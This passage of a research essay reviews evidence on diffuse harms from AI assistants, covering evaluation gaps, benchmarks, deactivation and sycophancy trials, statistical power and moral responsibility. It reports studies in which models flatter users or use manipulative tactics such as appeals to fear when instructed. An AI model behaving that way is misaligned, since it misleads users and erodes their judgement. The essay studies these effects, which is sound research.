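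Li and colleagues hypothesize that AI assistants could create tighter feedback than social media does. A feed mostly selects and orders existing posts, while an assistant can write a new reply to the user's latest objection. An assistant with memory can also use what a user said about her marriage when she later asks about her job. Li and colleagues say that this comparison does not show that repeated AI use is harmful. Repetition can also strengthen learning and provide useful support.

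They are right about the inference. Showing that safety work underestimates these harms is harder, because it requires some idea of how large they are. The more modest claim that safety work mostly leaves them unmeasured is easier to check.

### What developers and researchers evaluate

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored how much detail the reports and later sources gave in seven areas: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and content moderators. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand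 the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

Part of this gap is probably due to how Reuel and colleagues collected their sources. They searched for outside evaluations area by area, so a paper on bias was likely to describe a test for bias in detail, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every area it didn't mention. But developers have also reported less in some areas over time, especially on environmental costs after the third quarter of 2023.

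Reuel and colleagues also conducted ten interviews with people at model developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content received the most consistent attention, and another interviewee suggested that it was easier to define and measure than the other areas. That suggestion fits Li and colleagues' point about measurement.

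The seven areas do not include weaker judgement or lower trust. The classification that Reuel and colleagues used also covers effects on people and society, such as trust, inequality and concentration of authority. They left these out because the effects depend on how people use a model, and they wanted to survey what developers can evaluate before people use it. This limit was sensible, but it means the developers' poor scores were in the areas that are easier to evaluate.

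Some developers do test for problems linked to long-term use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* includes a test for "emotional reliance", which normally develops over many conversations. The test measures how often the model avoids responses that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. A model could get a perfect score even if a lonely user talks to it for four hours every evening, because each reply could be kind and within the rules. The test is still worth running, because developers can fix replies that encourage dependence.

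Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 on both single requests and longer conversations, on subjects including user well-being. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in the longer conversations. Single replies can therefore be an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in one conversation, and even more so over a year of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that, in its tests of whether the model behaves as intended, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

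### The worst five per cent

Some newer benchmarks measure more than the average response. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged every response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and their judgements were turned into a harm score from 0 to 1 for each category. If the scores are *b*, *f*, *e* and *k*, the combined harm is *H* = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *e*)(1 − *k*), and the risk score is −ln(1 − *H*). A response that scores 0.5 in every category has a combined harm of 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94 and a risk score of 2.77.

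The main result for each model is its average risk score on the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). It ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for the largest Llama model. Looking at the worst responses makes sense when a single one could do lasting damage, but here it gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary average, with only two neighbouring models swapped.

Focusing on a model's worst responses may miss diffuse harm. Suppose a model is slightly overconfident in every response, and each response scores 0.02 for unreliable information and 0 in the other categories. Its risk score would be about 0.02 both on average and on the worst 5% of prompts, far better than any of the 11 models. Yet across millions of users, that slight overconfidence could cause thousands of bad decisions. The SHARP score would reflect the flaw but make it look negligible. Abhishek and colleagues do not intend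 their scores to estimate real-world rates of harm.

### Manipulation experiments

Experiments with people can detect effects that scoring outputs would miss. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. Some then read cards that favoured one side, and others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns.

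The researchers told the model to argue for a particular side, and in one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Afterwards participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to use them, and 8.8% when they didn't. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Someone who only counted manipulative replies would have expected the first version to influence people much more. The count still matters, because Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm even when it fails.

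These experiments could detect a small effect spread over many people if it appeared within one conversation. If participants were evenly divided, each topic had about 1,100 people per condition, which is usually enough to detect an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations between two groups on a continuous measure. But nobody took part for months, so the experiments could not detect slow changes. Participants who were persuaded were also not necessarily harmed, since the model may have made a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only partly address effects on groups and society.

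| Possible diffuse harm | SHARP | Manipulation experiments |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer loses the ability to check code | No, because no users take part | No, because each person has one conversation and takes no test of skill |
| Millions of users become slightly overconfident | Only the overconfidence in the responses | Possibly, if researchers added a measure of confidence and the change was quick |
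| Many systems fail the same people | Not from each model's score, though researchers could check whether models fail on the same prompts | No, because they tested one model |
| People stop believing genuine recordings | No | No, because participants do not judge recordings |

### Simulated users

Studies that follow users for a year are slow, so researchers often have a language model play the user instead. *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns to test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users without good reason. The simulated user bases each new challenge on the tested model's last reply, as a person could in a real argument.

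Some patterns would appear only over several conversations. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her once that the other person is probably just busy is fine, but weeks of such reassurance could delay her looking at the situation honestly. Li and colleagues suggest varying the assistant's memory settings, the pauses between sessions and the order in which a user reveals things. Evaluators could then check, for instance, whether the assistant's answers about an unresolved quarrel become more certain.

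Suppose evaluators simulate a junior engineer who asks an assistant thirty questions a day for fifty days. In 20% of its early replies, the assistant asks what she has already tried. That share falls to 5% as its memory fills with her requests for quick answers, but stays at 20% when memory is switched off. This would be good evidence that memory makes the assistant worse at encouraging practice. It would not show that engineers lose skill, because the test included no real engineers.

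The same limit applies to emotional harms. *AI Psychosis* (2026) studies delusion-related language using simulated users based on people's Reddit posts, because the researchers had no real chatbot conversations from those people. If a simulated user's language becomes more delusional, that is a reason to study real users, but it doesn't show that a real person became ill. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for social conversations with chatbots, leaves attachment and dependence to long-term research on real users.

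Even results about the assistant can depend on who plays the user. *FIGS* (2026) tested three assistants with three user simulators. Sycophancy rates barely changed (38% to 42% for one assistant), but failures on the benchmark's other measure rose steeply with stronger simulators. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic conversations than in real ones. Evaluators should therefore try several simulators and compare at least some results with real conversations.

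Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and judge them, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models but were much worse at predicting individual judgements. They also discussed different topics from the real people and were far more like one another. Newer models may make better simulators, but if simulated users are too alike, a test could miss a harm that affects only a vulnerable minority.

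### Incident databases

Incident databases could in principle catch harms that pre-release tests miss. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. Each entry collects media reports about the same event, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) counted 962 incidents as of March 2025. The engineer's loss would probably not appear there, because it didn't happen on a particular day and journalists had no event to report.

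Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that even the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is hard to date, because it is unclear when the authorities introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm or when the harm to families ended. The database's editors include some harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them, but they find these the hardest to analyse and compare.

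A broader definition of an incident helps only a little. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which includes a "circumstance or series of events". A gradual loss of skill across a profession could qualify, but the OECD's monitor also relies on public reports, so someone would first have to notice the loss and publicise it.

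The same paper suggests that the number of recorded incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of AI harm, because people underreport these harms. For a diffuse harm, that lower bound could be close to zero whether the harm is enormous or doesn't exist, so a lack of recorded incidents is not reassuring.

### Missing methods for aggregate effects

Bengio and colleagues discuss whether many small losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cause wider damage. They call this "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such effects. They add that autonomy has no agreed definition, long-term studies are scarce, and researchers have limited access to real conversations.

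Researchers can already measure some diffuse harms, such as correlated failure, loss of variety and overload, from records of many outputs, decisions or unfinished tasks. A loss of people's judgement may leave no such record, so researchers have to test the same people repeatedly and compare them with similar people who use AI less or differently.

Limited access to conversations makes this harder, because different organizations often hold the necessary information. A university can test engineers' fault-finding every six months but usually can't see what they asked their AI assistants. The developer may have all those conversations but not the test scores.

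## Measuring the effects of sustained use

Researchers seldom study AI users for long, even where lasting effects are an obvious concern. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) sampled 91 papers on emotional support chatbots and similar systems. Judging by their titles and abstracts, none measured whether users got better at coping or at making their own decisions, and none followed users over time. Some of the full papers may report such measurements or follow-up, but probably not many do.

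Since early 2025, several teams have run randomised trials lasting two to four weeks, far shorter than the engineer's year but much longer than the 15 minutes of Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments. What such a trial can establish depends mostly on what the researchers randomise: whether people use AI, how the AI behaves, or whether people have to give it up.

### Asking people to use AI

People often feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes experiments in which one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. People who had such a conversation every day for a week also felt less lonely. But someone can feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month if the conversations replace evenings with friends.

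*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, run by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to type to a chatbot or to speak with one that had a neutral or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. In the updated version of the paper, none of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

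That association doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how much to chat. Suppose half of them have a bad month, chat for 20 minutes a day and finish with an average loneliness score of 58, when they would have reached 60 without the chatbot. The other half have an ordinary month, chat for five minutes a day and finish at 50, as they would have anyway. The heavy users end up eight points lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot helped them. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't fix this, since the bad month came later. The trial also couldn't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one.

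A much larger French trial did have a group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. This half became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and ate more dinners alone. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*), and they mostly found the conversations pleasant.

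This is strong evidence that the instruction did harm on average. The researchers had not assumed it would, and their trial plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), gave reasons why daily conversations might help people as well as why they might hurt. It is less clear that AI itself caused the harm. The instruction made people dwell on personal matters every day, and Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations may sometimes prolong rumination, but keeping a diary might do the same. Some participants would also never have chosen to confide in a chatbot, and they may have got less out of it than people who do.

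In a smaller trial, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), first-year students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students were in a better mood after the chatbot than after the journal, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. The chatbot did no visible harm in this trial, but it was a poor substitute for texting a stranger. In UBC Psychology's account of the trial, one of the researchers suggested that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", though the trial didn't test that explanation.

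### Changing how the AI behaves

Trials that assign different conversational styles are the most useful to developers, who control how their assistants talk but not how often people feel lonely. However, the results only show how one style compares with another.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o, using a version that agreed with them, a neutral version or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no AI. People with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The agreeable group spent just as much time with others, but came closer to preferring AI over friends and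 family for advice.

Someone reading these conversations could easily have spotted the flattery, but couldn't have known that participants were enjoying their friends' company a little less. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants' lower satisfaction with their friends was statistically linked to feeling almost as well understood by the AI as by the people around them.

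There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.19 points. Satisfaction was one of the trial's exploratory measures. The agreeable version did not differ significantly from the neutral one on three of the trial's four main outcomes, such as whether people felt understood by other humans. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise. Agreement is most likely to do harm in these cases, and most people's conversations with an assistant aren't like them.

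Users may still prefer the version that leaves them less satisfied. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles briefly, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

First impressions may exaggerate how much people like such styles in the long run. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging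 than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to four points. But participants who had the warmer versions said they would be sadder to lose them and were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

The warmer versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health (estimated difference 0 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who talked about their feelings ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who talked about politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm, although the gap also fits the idea that daily talk about one's problems prolongs them. Compared with people who had spoken to the AI only once, those who discussed their feelings were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off. However, the researchers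 had not randomly divided people between the month-long study and the single conversation.

### Taking AI away

Most people use AI assistants for tasks rather than company, and many have done so for years. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 such people, all regular ChatGPT users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. They blocked the most common assistants with a browser extension and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

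Zhao and colleagues found that, compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met other people in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). There was no significant effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% described turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. About 42% noticed little or no change.

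Of these trials, this one comes closest to the case of the engineer who stopped asking her colleagues questions. Its participants did not have to be seeking friendship from a chatbot. An accurate recipe from ChatGPT is a good output, but it also replaces a phone call to a mother who knows the recipe.

Two weeks without AI is an imperfect guide to the effects of using it for years. Smokers often feel worse for the first two weeks after quitting, but this isn't evidence that smoking was good for them. A two-week trial can also understate harm because friendships and habits take longer than that to rebuild. Suppose two years of using an assistant have reduced the number of colleagues an engineer talks to each week from ten to six. If she talks to seven during the trial, the measured loss will be one colleague, although the real loss is four. The trial could also overstate the harm if she phones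 several people because the experiment is a novelty, then loses interest by the third week.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a longer trial would have found larger effects. The difference in daily social contact grew over the fortnight, and loneliness fell most among people who had used ChatGPT the longest. But people chose when to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ in other ways. The reduction in loneliness was still present two weeks after people could use AI again, but by then only 442 of them were answering the survey, and those who had given up AI said they were still using it less.

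### What social media experiments found

Zhao and colleagues took their method from research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent more time with friends and family, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. Allcott and another large team later ran two trials with about 35,000 people over the six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.04. Both studies found real benefits, but much smaller ones than public debate about social media would suggest.

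Other experiments changed what people saw on social media without asking them to stop using the platforms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months, instead of posts chosen by an algorithm. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change measurably affected how politically polarised users were.

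These null results are a reason not to assume that a bias in an assistant's outputs will change its users. Thousands of the posts each participant saw were different, yet their attitudes hardly changed. But it's fair to conclude only that three months of a different feed did little to change individuals' opinions in late 2020, not that feeds have no political effects. Participants had already used the old feeds for years, the election exposed them to a lot of other political content, and their friends' feeds stayed the same. Critics also pointed out that Meta, which ran the platforms, had made temporary emergency changes to its normal algorithm during the same period.

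### Self-report, volunteers and dropouts

Most outcomes in the AI trials are answers to survey questions, and participants knew whether they had given up AI. Someone who has heard that a "digital detox" is good for her may say she feels less lonely because she expects to. Zhao and colleagues had the comparison group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem, but a one-day break is unlikely to create the same expectations as a fourteen-day one.

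In a follow-up two weeks after the trial, people from the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than people from the one-day group. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records cover fewer people and only one assistant, but they are a reason to be cautious about the self-reported figure.

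Kirk and colleagues tried to avoid relying on self-report by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once. The measure is ingenious but hard to interpret, because some participants may have become attached to the AI and others may just have been polite. For diffuse harm, it would be more informative to test how well participants find faults or to count their phone calls.

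Volunteers can also differ from other users. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who depend on it for their jobs. Ibrahim and colleagues' sample matched the population in age and sex, but such samples can still miss people too busy or unwell to join a study.

Dropouts are more likely to bias a comparison when one group loses more people than the other. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the one-day group completed the main trial's final survey. The 14-day group could earn $80 for complying, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. Suppose the one-day group's extra leavers, about 12 in every 100, had become half a standard deviation less lonely than the people who stayed. If they had stayed, the group's average loneliness would have been lower by 12 × 0.5 / 86 = 0.07, most of the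 0.10 difference that the researchers found. There is no evidence that this happened, and it would be odd if the happiest people left. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results after reweighting the data to account for dropouts, but reweighting can't fully correct for reasons for leaving that the surveys didn't record.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. In each of two equal groups they need

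*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect size | People per group | An effect of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 170 | The smallest that Zhao and colleagues planned to detect |
| 0.2 | About 390 | Lower satisfaction with social life among users of agreeable AI |
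| 0.1 | About 1,570 | The fall in loneliness after a fortnight without AI |
| 0.06 | About 4,400 | Worse emotional health after talking about feelings than about politics |
| 0.02 | About 39,000 | Two months' loss, if an engineer loses 0.01 a month |

Readers can check the formula against the plan for the French trial, in which Fréget and colleagues expected 4,000 people per group and calculated that they could detect an effect of about 0.06. A trial that large can detect effects too small for any participant to notice, so a statistically clear result may still reflect a small effect.

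Researchers need fewer participants if they also measure everyone before the trial. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier scores reduces the required number of participants by 0.7², or about half. Surveying people repeatedly also helps, and is partly why Zhao and colleagues could detect an effect a third the size of the one they had planned for. But when a trial is only just large enough, estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be inflated by chance, so the true effect on loneliness may well be smaller than 0.10.

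A trial also needs more participants when some of them don't do what the researchers ask. If only half comply, the average effect is about half as large and the trial needs four times as many people. At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, participant payments alone would cost about $5 million for two groups of 39,000. Even an effect of 0.02 could matter across hundreds of millions of users, and a company that already has those users could detect it far more cheaply than a university.

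The formula also helps interpret null results. Fang and colleagues had roughly 330 people for each way of talking to the chatbot, enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or a little less with adjustment. Their trial therefore leaves open whether an engaging voice makes people 0.1 standard deviations lonelier than text does. Kirk and colleagues' interval is much more reassuring, because it makes a difference in emotional health larger than about 0.05 unlikely, at least over four weeks.

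### Effects that people share

All of these trials randomised individuals, so they can miss spillovers. If a participant in the French trial skips dinner with her brother, he eats alone too, but nobody surveys him. Someone who gives up AI for a fortnight can ask colleagues who still have it and may have time to help. If the whole office gave it up, people might talk more, or they might be too busy to answer one another.

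Randomising whole workplaces or schools would capture these effects. Researchers can also vary how many people in each workplace get the assistant. For example, they could vary this across three groups of offices and later give everyone a fault-finding test without AI.

| Engineers with the assistant | Users' average | Non-users' average |
|---|---|---|
| None | No users | 70 |
| Half | 67 | 67 |
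| All | 64 | No non-users |

In the middle group, users and non-users score the same, and only the comparison between offices shows that everyone there has lost three points.

But such trials need many more people. Engineers in one office share managers, training and hiring standards, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred engineers from a hundred offices. If each office has *m* people, and a fraction *ρ* of the variation in scores is between offices, researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 100 engineers per office and *ρ* at 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would then take about 9,300 engineers per group, in 94 offices, instead of the 1,570 needed if their scores were independent. However large the offices were, the trial would need at least 79 offices per group.

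Few employers would withhold a useful AI assistant from half their offices for years, but many introduce new tools gradually. If a firm chose the order at random, researchers could compare offices that already had the assistant with offices still waiting for it. Suppose that after a year, average scores have fallen from 70 to 66 in the early offices and from 70 to 69 in the waiting offices. The estimated effect is −4 − (−1) = −3 points, because whatever lowered scores in the waiting offices presumably affected the early offices too.

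Facebook's early growth happened to follow this design, as the site opened to one group of American colleges after another between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't yet. It estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, averaged over all students, including those who never opened an account, an effect that deactivation trials can't measure. Because the order of the rollout wasn't random, the estimate depends on the assumption that mental health at the colleges would otherwise have followed similar trends.

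A staggered rollout can measure long-term effects only while some offices are still waiting for the assistant. If the last office gets it after a year, there is no comparison group for the second year. The comparison is also harder to protect with AI than it was with Facebook, because engineers in a waiting office can use an assistant on their own phones. The trial would then measure what the firm's official tool adds to whatever people already use.

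In a long panel, researchers can survey the same people repeatedly for years without withholding anything from them. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. The direction of the relationship therefore seems to depend on how researchers measure loneliness.

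A panel can establish which change came first, but the first change may not have caused the second. For example, an engineer who expects to lose her job may start confiding in a chatbot in March, then become lonely in June because she no longer sees her coworkers. Panels also lose participants. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one of Folk and Dunn's surveys, 979 answered all four, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*. If the loneliest people stopped answering, the panel would miss the cases it was meant to detect.

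### Many outcomes and selective reporting

The more outcomes a trial measures, such as loneliness, mood, life satisfaction, friendships, meals and sleep, the more likely it is to find an apparent effect by chance. If an AI assistant had no effect and researchers tested 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers who then reported only the positive result could mislead readers even if all their data were accurate.

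Fang and colleagues' trial shows how unstable such patterns can be. In an early version of the paper, they reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that the advantage faded with heavy use. In the updated version, they found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. They were right to revise the claim, but the first version had already received a good deal of attention.

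Registering the main outcomes in advance lets readers see which results the researchers were looking for. Zhao and colleagues registered loneliness as a separate hypothesis, so they did not correct its *p*-value for the other outcomes. That value, the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, was 0.028. Loneliness was one of three main outcomes, and the strictest common correction would multiply the value by three, giving 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The finding is still more credible than this suggests, because the results for social contact were consistent with it and remained significant after a correction. I would not rely on it alone, and a larger replication would cost little relative to the number of people the question concerns.

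Before the French trial began, Fréget and colleagues sorted its outcomes into three families and committed to correcting for the number of tests within each. This makes it harder to dismiss their results as chance findings picked from many tests.

Large datasets don't remove the problem, because researchers can analyse them in so many ways. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran thousands of defensible analyses of surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use looked harmful, harmless or mildly beneficial depending on the analysis, so a team that ran only one could have published any of these conclusions in good faith. Overall, technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

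### Technology panics

Orben has also argued that worries of this kind recur. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), she describes how adults in the 1940s feared that children were addicted to radio dramas, and how similar fears followed about television, video games and social media. Each time, politicians asked scientists for answers, and the scientists started almost from scratch. Before they reached firm conclusions, the worry and the funding moved to a newer technology.

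Sceptics can reasonably use this history to lower their initial estimate of how likely AI assistants are to be doing serious damage. If most earlier alarms were exaggerated, the next one probably is too, unless something about it is different. But the history can't show that an assistant is harmless. Assistants answer each user's personal questions and write code for them, which radio didn't do. Past overreaction to radio also has no bearing on whether engineers who use AI can still find faults. And some earlier worries had a basis, since the deactivation trials found that leaving Facebook made people slightly happier.

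Orben's main complaint is that research is slow, but research on AI may be moving faster. The first large Facebook deactivation trial took place 14 years after the site opened. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, and they borrowed the comparison group's short deactivation from the Facebook research. They also point out that people who have never used AI are getting harder to find. A firm can still spend an afternoon testing its engineers before it introduces an AI assistant.

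## Who is responsible when no single act caused the harm

Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant to engineers in a random half of its offices. Two years later, new engineers in those offices score 64 on a fault-finding test taken without AI, compared with 70 elsewhere. The developer's researchers had found that newcomers keep their skills if the assistant first asks what they have tried, but the developer left this feature off because users disliked it. The firm shortened deadlines in the offices with the assistant and stopped paying senior staff there to mentor. The engineers asked the assistant instead of one another. A regulator could have asked the developer for its research but didn't. The developer, the firm, the engineers and the regulator all contributed to the six-point gap, though none of them wanted newcomers to get worse at their jobs.

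### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is in charge may punish a minister for something she couldn't have known about, while blaming the whole department lets each official escape personal blame. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, holding each one responsible if she helped cause the outcome and couldn't plead ignorance or compulsion.

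By this test, the case against the developer is strongest, because the developer knew about the problem and had a remedy. The firm's managers knew that mentoring had stopped but may not have known what harm that would do. Each engineer contributed a little, mostly without knowing it, and had few alternatives under the deadlines. If the developer had never studied the problem, everyone might have an excuse, so responsibility depends heavily on whether somebody had a duty to find out.

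Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied Thompson's idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, a lack of hardware safeguards, uninformative error messages and the manufacturer's slow response to complaints all contributed. Nissenbaum warned that people also avoid blame by treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and disclaiming liability for software they sell. She argued that people may be responsible even when it is hard to identify them.

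Smuha finds many hands at three levels in AI. Components from different companies interact within a system, different people within an organisation contribute to how it uses the system, and many organisations use similar systems at once. The newcomers' lost points involve all three levels if their firm's competitors have also stopped mentoring, since a newcomer then can't find a better teacher by changing jobs. Unlike a patient with radiation burns, who knows that something went wrong, the newcomers would not have known about their loss without the test.

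### Taking part

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the fires would have been about as bad if any one of them had not. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intentionally did his part in what they did together. On this view, we don't have to settle whether a tiny contribution makes a difference, which Parfit's critics and defenders dispute.

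The principle fits the developer's staff fairly well. They work together to build and sell the assistant, so even someone who only designed the payment page took part in a project that caused newcomers to lose six points. She didn't intend that loss, but Kutz's principle covers harms that a group causes as well as wrongs it intends. This doesn't make her as blameworthy as the executive who left the feature off. Kutz allows the right response to differ with a person's role, and she might only be obliged to speak up.

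The idea of a joint project fits the users badly. Two engineers who each ask an assistant about a failing test are no more acting together than two strangers driving to work. Kutz recognised the same difficulty with pollution, which people cause collectively without coordinating, and he fell back on a weaker kind of accountability, based partly on their shared way of life. That seems about right for the engineers. They have some reason to care about how their habits affect newcomers, but it would be odd to call them accomplices.

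### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice began with a mother who loses her home through no particular person's fault. Young thought that looking for culprits was often the wrong approach to such cases. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she contrasts two models of responsibility. The liability model, familiar from courts, assigns responsibility to those whose past actions caused a harm and usually absolves everyone else. Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together, and sharing it doesn't make them guilty.

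People share this responsibility to different degrees, and Young gives four grounds for deciding what each should do. Power is how much influence someone has over the process. Privilege is how much they benefit from it. Interest is how much they stand to gain from changing it, so victims have responsibilities too. Collective ability is whether they belong to a group that can already act together, such as a trade union. The table applies Thompson's, Kutz's and Young's accounts to the firm, assuming for the sake of argument that the newcomers' loss is unjust.

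| | Thompson: contributed, without a good excuse? | Kutz: took part in a joint project? | Young: grounds for helping to change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, since it knew of a remedy | Yes, its staff built and sold the product together | Power over the design, and privilege from its profits |
| Deployer (the firm) | Yes for cutting mentoring, less clearly for the full effect | Yes, its managers planned the change together | Power over deadlines, and privilege from the time saved |
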